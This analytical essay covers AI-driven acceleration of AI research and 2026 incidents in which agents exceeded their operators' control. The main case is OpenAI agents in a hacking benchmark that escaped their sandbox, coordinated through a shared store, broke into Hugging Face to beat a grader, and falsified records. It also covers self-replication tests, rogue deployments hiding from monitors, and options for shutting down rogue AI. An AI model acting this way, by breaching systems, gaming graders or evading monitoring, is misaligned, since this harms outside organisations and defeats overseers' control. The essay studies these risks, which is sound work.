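If AI does half the work of AI research, even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace of that research. For further gains, AI has to take over some of the work that humans still do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which better technology both increases the work AI does per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on each other, cheaper copies of the same AI are much less useful than an AI that can do something new. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it can't show that AI research would keep speeding itself up despite them.

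### An outside look at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, is the best available evidence on actual progress. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on staff and the computing used for training, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

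Its main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI would be making research go about 1.6 times as fast.

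Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, on which AI tends to do best. The estimate also depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. He also reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. That was a substantial acceleration, but it didn't establish that the pace had doubled.

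METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. This worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

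METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report and agrees that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

None of this shows that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout, and a better tool can double the pace of research once without causing a second doubling. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That gain may not recur, because the share can't grow 100-fold again unless it began below 0.01%.

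### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing used for training and other outside inputs stay the same. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

strength = return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

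The loop sustains itself if its strength is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research, which corresponds to r, to be about 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. To sustain the loop, a doubling of efficiency therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% for each ECI point.

They then compared this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. By spring 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as the threshold requires.

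Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September, he calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from how much one trusts employees' opinions of their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If we put 1.4 into the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, effort rises by about 2% per point, and the loop is about seven times too weak.

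Naam's other evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks, which he thinks show that AI can automate only short pieces of the work. In November, he added that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they exclude messy work that a computer can't mark. He also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's findings have weakened that claim, but they concern Anthropic, which may differ from OpenAI.

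The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely, according to the blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They found that progress had sped up but that each unit of progress had required more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

The latest self-reports could change the answer. METR's informal polls found that Anthropic employees who used the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure others had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The gain per point would be right at the threshold if the two models were 4.5 ECI points apart, but 9% again if they were eight points apart. A company moving at twice the usual pace gains 4.5 points in about two months, so a modest error in the scores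 would reverse the conclusion. Feeling 12 times as productive also doesn't mean producing 12 times as much research, particularly when overall progress has only doubled.

A loop could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program use chips more efficiently. If a program already runs at half of a chip's top speed, AI can at most double its speed. They therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when the easy gains run out. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow fields, including programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy.

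### Measuring a self-sustaining loop

The clearest sign would be algorithmic efficiency doubling faster and faster at a company whose staff and computing had stopped growing. Every leading company is still adding both, so researchers would have to subtract the effect of the extra people and chips, and they would need the company's records to do that. The speedup could also take a long time to become visible. If r were 1.2 and the first doubling took six months, the next would take 5.3 months and the one after that 4.8, differences much too small to detect in data as uncertain as METR's. Nearly two years would pass before the doubling time fell to 3.8 months, after four doublings.

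A company could get an answer much sooner by running an experiment. When it finished a new model, it could randomly assign some research teams to use it while others kept the old one. Every team would have the same number of people and amount of computing for experiments. After a couple of months, the company would compare how much each group had reduced the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the teams with the new model had done at least 15% more research per ECI point of difference between the models, the loop would be close to sustaining itself. The exact threshold depends on the return to research, so the company would also have to publish how fast its efficiency was improving and how it divided its research budget among staff, experiments and agents. By repeating the trial with each new model, it could see whether the gain per point was rising towards the threshold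 or falling as computing became the bottleneck.

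## Whether AI agents have already acted beyond their operators' control

AI agents repeatedly acted beyond their operators' control in 2026. They escaped environments their developers had built to contain them, used accounts without permission and broke into other organisations' computers. In the largest known case, hundreds of agents worked together for days before their operator noticed. No known case amounts to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people regained control at a bearable cost. But the public record is incomplete, and some cases were harder to stop than they should have been.

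### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people can download. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have kept it away from the public Internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to see the models' full abilities.

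Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

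OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Some were given impossible exercises, because the software flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. These agents began looking for ways to cheat. They could all fetch programs from a shared internal software store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. One agent started leaving notes in the store, others answered, and the store became a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

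The agents were surprisingly well organised. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's score but give the group useful information. The agents also quarrelled and duplicated work. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the group reached several results that no single agent of similar ability would have managed. This is better evidence for the power of groups than the small experiments described earlier, although nobody has run the same exercises with one agent given all the group's time.

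The agents mainly aimed to get a passing grade. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They hesitated to use it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained each answer. They therefore spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

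The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for information about the grader. They used login details that other people had left exposed online, found weaknesses in the company's systems and, on 11 July, began running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the intruder was after reference solutions. The first account is probably more accurate, because Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions. On either account, the agents behaved much as one would expect if training had rewarded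 high scores more reliably than honest work.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. At least one refused. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

About 7% of the records contained falsified results, because some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests in which the agents were trying to fool the grader. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, investigators who rely on such records can't be sure they would notice a more careful forgery.

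The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes, and they didn't check OpenAI's separate account of what happened before and after the attack. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. One commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted something closer to an air-crash investigation.

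According to that account, a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of source code. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They did less damage than this access would have allowed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

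### Missed warnings

OpenAI's report also contains a detailed chronology, which shows how many chances the company had to prevent the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to get out of its sandbox and fails |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the Internet, and around this time an internal team sees some of this activity |
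| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the tests continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the software store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the Internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
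| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all work with the main model involved |

Fifty-four days passed between 26 May and 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical report describes several signs the company missed or didn't act on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were and had already reported the intrusion to the police.

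Hugging Face, not OpenAI, therefore ended the attack. It had some luck, because a large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

The failure of the repair on 5 and 6 July is more worrying than the missed alerts. OpenAI's staff found the intrusion, removed the access that had made it possible and rebuilt the system, but about two days later agents got back onto the Internet by another route. Some of them ran on a model that was being trained while the earlier message board existed, and it may have learned from this that such things were possible.

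The alert of 19 July, at 12:03, concerned a different problem, an intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets. Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one behind the July attack, but they regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Later agents can take advantage of what an earlier agent did, even after its run has ended.

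OpenAI states that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an alert may not have been enough. When staff received the 27 June alert, they correctly traced it to the hacking tests but decided that nothing needed to be stopped.

### Other agents, other companies

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost track of its agents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 systems.

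These agents didn't necessarily disobey anyone. A security specialist writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that some of the year's cases involved agents breaking out of their isolation, while in others a configuration error had left the Internet open and the agents had been told they were in a simulation. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise is following its instructions. The company is breached either way, but in this case the remedy is a better test setup, and training the agent to be more obedient would hardly help.

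Meta has also said that its AI got into systems where it shouldn't have been, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The trade-news article *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left a test and reached a real organisation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents of misbehaviour that METR had recorded across all the major companies, though many presumably never affected an outsider.

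Most such reports don't show how often agents behave well, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests do. Its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live Internet, in 10 of 122 runs (8%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The rate applies only to the institute's test conditions, but even 4% would matter to a company that starts thousands of runs a day.

After July, OpenAI began searching its old records for other misbehaviour and found a lot of it. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had gone too far on their websites during training and testing, as Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reported. Some examples:

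- In June, agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in September. They also reached unpublished records of past bushfires on a New South Wales government site, according to newmoney's *AI agents*.
- Agents made unauthorised edits to Wikipedia. The edits were tests that readers never saw, but the agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, as Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports.
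- Agents copied 53 pictures that ChatGPT users had uploaded to outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI couldn't warn the users, because it had removed the information that linked them to the pictures, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*.

OpenAI notified organisations of possible weaknesses even when it wasn't clear whether the information involved had been public anyway, so the figure of 100 may include organisations where agents reached nothing private.

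The cases since September are more informative because the danger was well known by then. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of California's lawsuit against the company, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people intervened. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, and most of the delay now came from the response.

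Trajectory Labs, a research company, told AI agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents started probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test the agents were asked about. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that some posed as Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy and a message line, which received 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents realised it was a copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

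The same month, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

Cases from ordinary use are rarer and less well documented. In February 2026, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. AI Frontier's *Week 7, 2026* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, lists a second case of an agent publishing a hostile article about a person, but this may be the same event. It is also hard to know whether the agent's owner lost control of it or didn't mind.

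People have also blamed agents for too much. In November there were outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator, and the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

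### The cases side by side

| Case | Setting | Safeguards | Harm | Who noticed | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Test | Product safeguards off, sandbox failed | Break-in, stolen code and passwords | Hugging Face | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three organisations, from April | Test | Internet left open by mistake | Three break-ins, malicious package on 15 systems | Anthropic | Unclear, disclosed on 30 July |
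| UK AI Security Institute | Test | Unclear | Unsanctioned actions on the Internet | The institute | Unclear |
| Medicare portal, June | Training or testing | Unclear | Unauthorised access | OpenAI, in a later search | Unclear, found months later |
| Meta, summer | Test | Sandbox failed | Access to an outside system | Meta | Unclear |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Training | Strengthened sandbox failed | Use of an outside chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes | About two more hours |
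| Gemini agents and Epoch AI, October | Test | Agents told never to stop | Attempted break-ins | Epoch AI | At least three hours |

All seven cases come from training or testing. This is probably partly because the safeguards in finished products work fairly well, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor, and partly because developers keep better records of their tests than of what their customers' agents do.

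The agents at OpenAI in May and July, and the Gemini agents in October, all had jobs they couldn't complete honestly, and training or instructions that favoured persistence. In ordinary use, people often give agents impossible jobs, usually without realising it, for instance by asking for a file that no longer exists. Most agents presumably report that they have failed, but it would be useful to know how many don't.

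On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack on Hugging Face was probably only a deviation, since the damage was modest and Hugging Face could repair it. It looks worse on their other measure, persistence, because OpenAI mistakenly thought it had fixed the problem on 6 July. A more capable group of agents looking for something more valuable than a grade could have done much more damage in the same two weeks.

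### Whether the known cases are a fair sample

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations. The count also seems to include agents that merely reached the Internet when they shouldn't have, so the incidents weren't necessarily all successful attacks.

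The companies don't yet know about every incident. OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records month by month, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and expects to find more incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those will turn out to be trivial or duplicates.

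One could estimate how many cases remain undiscovered with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the calculation would be:

total = (cases the company found × cases outsiders found) ÷ cases both found

Suppose OpenAI has found 80 cases, outside researchers have independently found 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total would be 160, including 70 that no one has found. The true total would be higher if some cases are easy for everyone to notice and others are hard, which is likely when agents tamper with their own records. This method would require OpenAI to publish its full list.

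The sample is biased in the other direction too. Developers turn safeguards off and test their most persistent models for hacking, and journalists write about the most dramatic results. An agent that sorts invoices has much less opportunity to misbehave. The known cases therefore probably overstate the rate at which agents in general exceed their permissions, while understating the total number of times it has happened.

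The most serious gap in the evidence on uncontrollable AI is still that an agent may have hidden too well for anyone to notice. Even if the 27 public incidents were a random sample, finding no agent among them that kept itself running would not be surprising if up to about 10% of all such incidents involved one. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Later agents may be better at hiding, but agents have been caught several times since the attack, so the fear that it would be the last warning looks exaggerated so far.

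A survey can look for harm without relying on company disclosures. In October 2026 Epoch AI polled American adults and found no detectable rise in cyber incidents. This makes a large wave of AI-driven fraud and hacking against ordinary people less likely, but a poll can easily miss a moderate increase. If 10% of people reported an incident in one poll of 1,000 adults, a second poll of the same size would have to find nearly 13% for the difference to be statistically significant. A rise to 12% would probably go unnoticed. People also can't report a break-in at a company that has never told them about it.

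### Whether an agent could keep itself going

In all these cases the agents' models ran on chips that their operators or a cloud company controlled. The agents at OpenAI sent commands to other people's computers but stopped when their runs ended. It would be much more serious if an agent copied itself to new machines and kept running there.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, separately measure four skills needed for self-replication: getting money and computing, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance of success on each one to reach that threshold.

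The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that AI models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Models released in 2026 presumably do better.

The tests take place in simplified environments, where no security team is trying to stop the agent, and they measure whether an agent can do something when asked, not whether it would do it unasked. Passing each part separately doesn't mean that an agent could do the whole job. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages, it would get through all of them only 13% of the time (0.6^4). Running many copies might not help, because they could all fail at the same point, for example where the developer guards the weights well.

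Size is another obstacle. A copy of a model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 per chip per hour, it costs nearly $600 a day to run. A capable agent might earn or steal that much, but somebody would eventually see the bill. Smaller open-weight models would be far cheaper to run, and an agent would not have to steal their weights, but they are less capable.

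The attack on Hugging Face is in some ways better evidence than the tests, because the agents faced real systems and defenders. They found passwords, stored stolen material in an outside account, took over other people's machines and left behind keys that later agents used. These are some of the skills that self-replication requires. No agent is known to have combined them to keep its own model running after its operator shut it down. One such case would be stronger evidence of approaching loss of control than many more break-ins, even if the agent did no damage.

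## Whether people could and would switch the machines off

People can stop almost any AI system if they know which machines it is running on. It is harder to stop a system without also stopping things that people need, and harder still when nobody knows where it is. The people who control the machines may also be unwilling to switch them off, because they usually lose money or time by doing so.

### The points of shutdown

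Someone who wants to stop an AI agent can act at several points, from the agent's task to the network that connects countries.

| Point | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The developer or customer who started the agent | Usually nothing |
| The account | The developer or cloud company that issued the login | Everything else that runs under the account |
| The model's files | The developer, and any cloud company that also runs the model | Every product that uses the model |
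| The data centre | The site's operator | All the tenants' work, including ordinary websites |
| The power supply | The grid operator, or the site's owner if it makes its own electricity | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbours |
| The wider network | Telephone and Internet companies, sometimes on a government's orders | Everything that needs the connection |

The first two take little effort to use, but agents can get around them more easily. Ending a task stops one agent but not others that later find its notes and passwords, as happened at OpenAI in July. The operator therefore also has to cancel every password the agent might have seen.

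The controls must also be out of the agents' reach. IT Brief UK reports that one of OpenAI's models, faced with many stuck programs, issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and had no effect. If the program that monitors the agents had been among those processes, a similar command could have shut it down.

A developer may need its cloud partners' help to withdraw a model completely. Cloud companies run OpenAI's models for their own customers on machines that, Epoch AI estimates, would add about 25% to OpenAI's computing, and at most 50%. If OpenAI shut down all the machines it rents, a fifth to a third of the combined total would keep running until someone else shut it down.

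Closing a data centre is much more certain to work, and nobody has to understand the fault first, but it is expensive. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, so a one-day closure would waste up to about $41 million in rent, plus the lost business.

Cutting the outside power supply may not stop the machines at once, because data centres have batteries and generators for power cuts. Cutting the network would stop agents from attacking anyone outside, but it would leave the chips running and could also lock out the engineers who manage the site remotely.

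### A few owners

The concentration of computing capacity makes it easier to stop a large part of the world's AI. The five largest owners held about 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 44% of the total, or about half a percent each on average. A government that wanted to stop advanced AI work would at least know which companies to contact.

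Large sites are also hard to hide, but satellite images show only the building and its cooling equipment, which reveal little about what the chips are doing. Outsiders could confirm that a site had shut down much more easily than that it had stopped one training run and continued its other work.

An American order to switch machines off would have no force in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, but that is still far more than a few thousand agents would need.

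The same concentration makes the owners hard to overrule. Hospitals, banks and government departments run ordinary software in these companies' clouds, so an order to close a data centre could harm many people who have nothing to do with AI. A long halt would also hurt builders, suppliers and investors, because investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Officials would depend on the companies for much of the evidence that a halt was necessary. A handful of companies already own most of the machines, although OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rightly states that no company or oligopoly should control the economy.

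### Copies on other people's machines

A model would be hard to switch off if it had copied itself to machines its developer doesn't run. No agent is known to have done this. A large model would need at least eight good AI chips, nearly $600 a day to pay for them, and some way to avoid attention.

METR studied the threat from rogue AI agents in 2024. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a short summary of the analysis, METR found that such agents could earn a lot from existing kinds of scams and get GPUs through illegitimate channels. It thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these agents. METR nevertheless gave testing for this threat a lower priority and turned to more general abilities such as adaptation.

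People wouldn't have to find every copy at once, though. As with an infectious disease, it matters how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it:

replacements per copy = average life of a copy ÷ time to set up a new one

Suppose that a copy needs 40 days to earn the money for a new one and set it up. If investigators find copies after 30 days on average, each copy leaves an average of 0.75 replacements, and 100 copies shrink to about six after ten generations. If investigators take 60 days, each leaves 1.5, and the 100 become nearly 6,000. A modest improvement in detection could therefore determine whether the copies die out or multiply. However, this calculation leaves out copies that lie dormant. A thousand gigabytes of storage costs perhaps $20 a month and looks like an ordinary backup.

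*Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, an online forum post, suggests that police cybercrime units would have to do part of the work, but points out that an AI might support itself legally, with freelance jobs or a small software business. Such an AI would be harder to find than a criminal one because nobody would complain to the police about its work.

Three developments affect how easily copies could survive:

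- With open-weight models, the developer can't withdraw the files, and thousands of people run the same model for good reasons, so one more copy looks normal. Defenders can at least study the same files for weaknesses.
- Rented computing lets a copy move without anyone delivering equipment. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and cut them off, but checks are less useful if the agent uses a stolen account or has a human helper.
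- Some newer training methods need less communication between sites. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, for example, lets groups of chips in different places train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange results. Closing one building might then only slow a training run.

Scattered machines would still be poorly suited to training a better model. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 40 years on 1,000 H100s, even with no delays between sites. Hidden copies could keep working and perhaps switch to better open-weight models as people published them, but they could hardly keep up with the leading companies by themselves.

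METR's newer work studies "rogue deployments", in which agents hide inside an AI company, where the chips and the model's files are already in place. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, reports that METR did its study in early 2026 and expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive for taking extra computing to training that rewards apparent success, and adds that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks.

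A hidden group of AI copies would need only a tiny part of a large company's machines. About 20 copies of a large model could run on 0.01% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. They would also have to evade the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. If the company discovered a hidden group, it could shut down the whole data centre, but copies scattered around the world would be harder to shut down.

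### Emergency measures

Governments have few good options if a dangerous AI has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered three options that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

| Measure | How it would work | Main cost | Main weakness |
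|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI | Specialised programs attack the rogue AI or compete with it for computing | They would also take over or damage machines that people need | People might lose control of them too |
| Internet shutdown | Governments and network companies cut connections | Enormous economic damage | The Internet has no central switch, and the chips keep running |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A nuclear explosion in space damages electronics on the ground | Loss of electricity and equipment over a huge area | Another nuclear power might retaliate, and some copies would survive |

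*How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about the study, describes two forms of the first measure. One is a "hunter-killer" AI that finds and disrupts the rogue system. The other is a population of "digital vermin", self-modifying programs that would spread through networks and use up the computing that the rogue AI needs. The article ranks this measure as causing the least collateral damage, though it calls the ranking arguable. The ranking seems right to me only if people can control the new programs, after having failed to control the rogue AI.

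A pulse also has limited reach, because an explosion 400 kilometres up is in direct line of sight of only about 3% of the Earth's surface. Destroying an AI with copies on several continents would therefore take dozens of explosions, many of them above countries that had not agreed to any. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports that RAND found none of the three measures reliable. Stopping an AI before it spreads makes far more sense than planning to destroy it afterwards.

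Officials would first have to work out what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack, participants played the senior security advisers to an American president. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later. Identifying who or what was behind the attack proved to be one of their main needs.

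That delay is realistic. In July, OpenAI didn't recognise the agents as its own until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes a September case in which agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research group Transluce found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently say who operated them. Nobody can end an agent's task or cancel its account without knowing who operates it. The incident hotline that the United States and China have agreed to set up might help if the operator is in the other country.

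### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some valuable work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which its best models could run code or reach the Internet | Attack on Hugging Face | Restored case by case |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
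| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent's escape to the Internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Safeguards had to catch up | Open-ended |

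During the summer, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). An agent escaped less than a month later, so the August pause had not fixed the problem.

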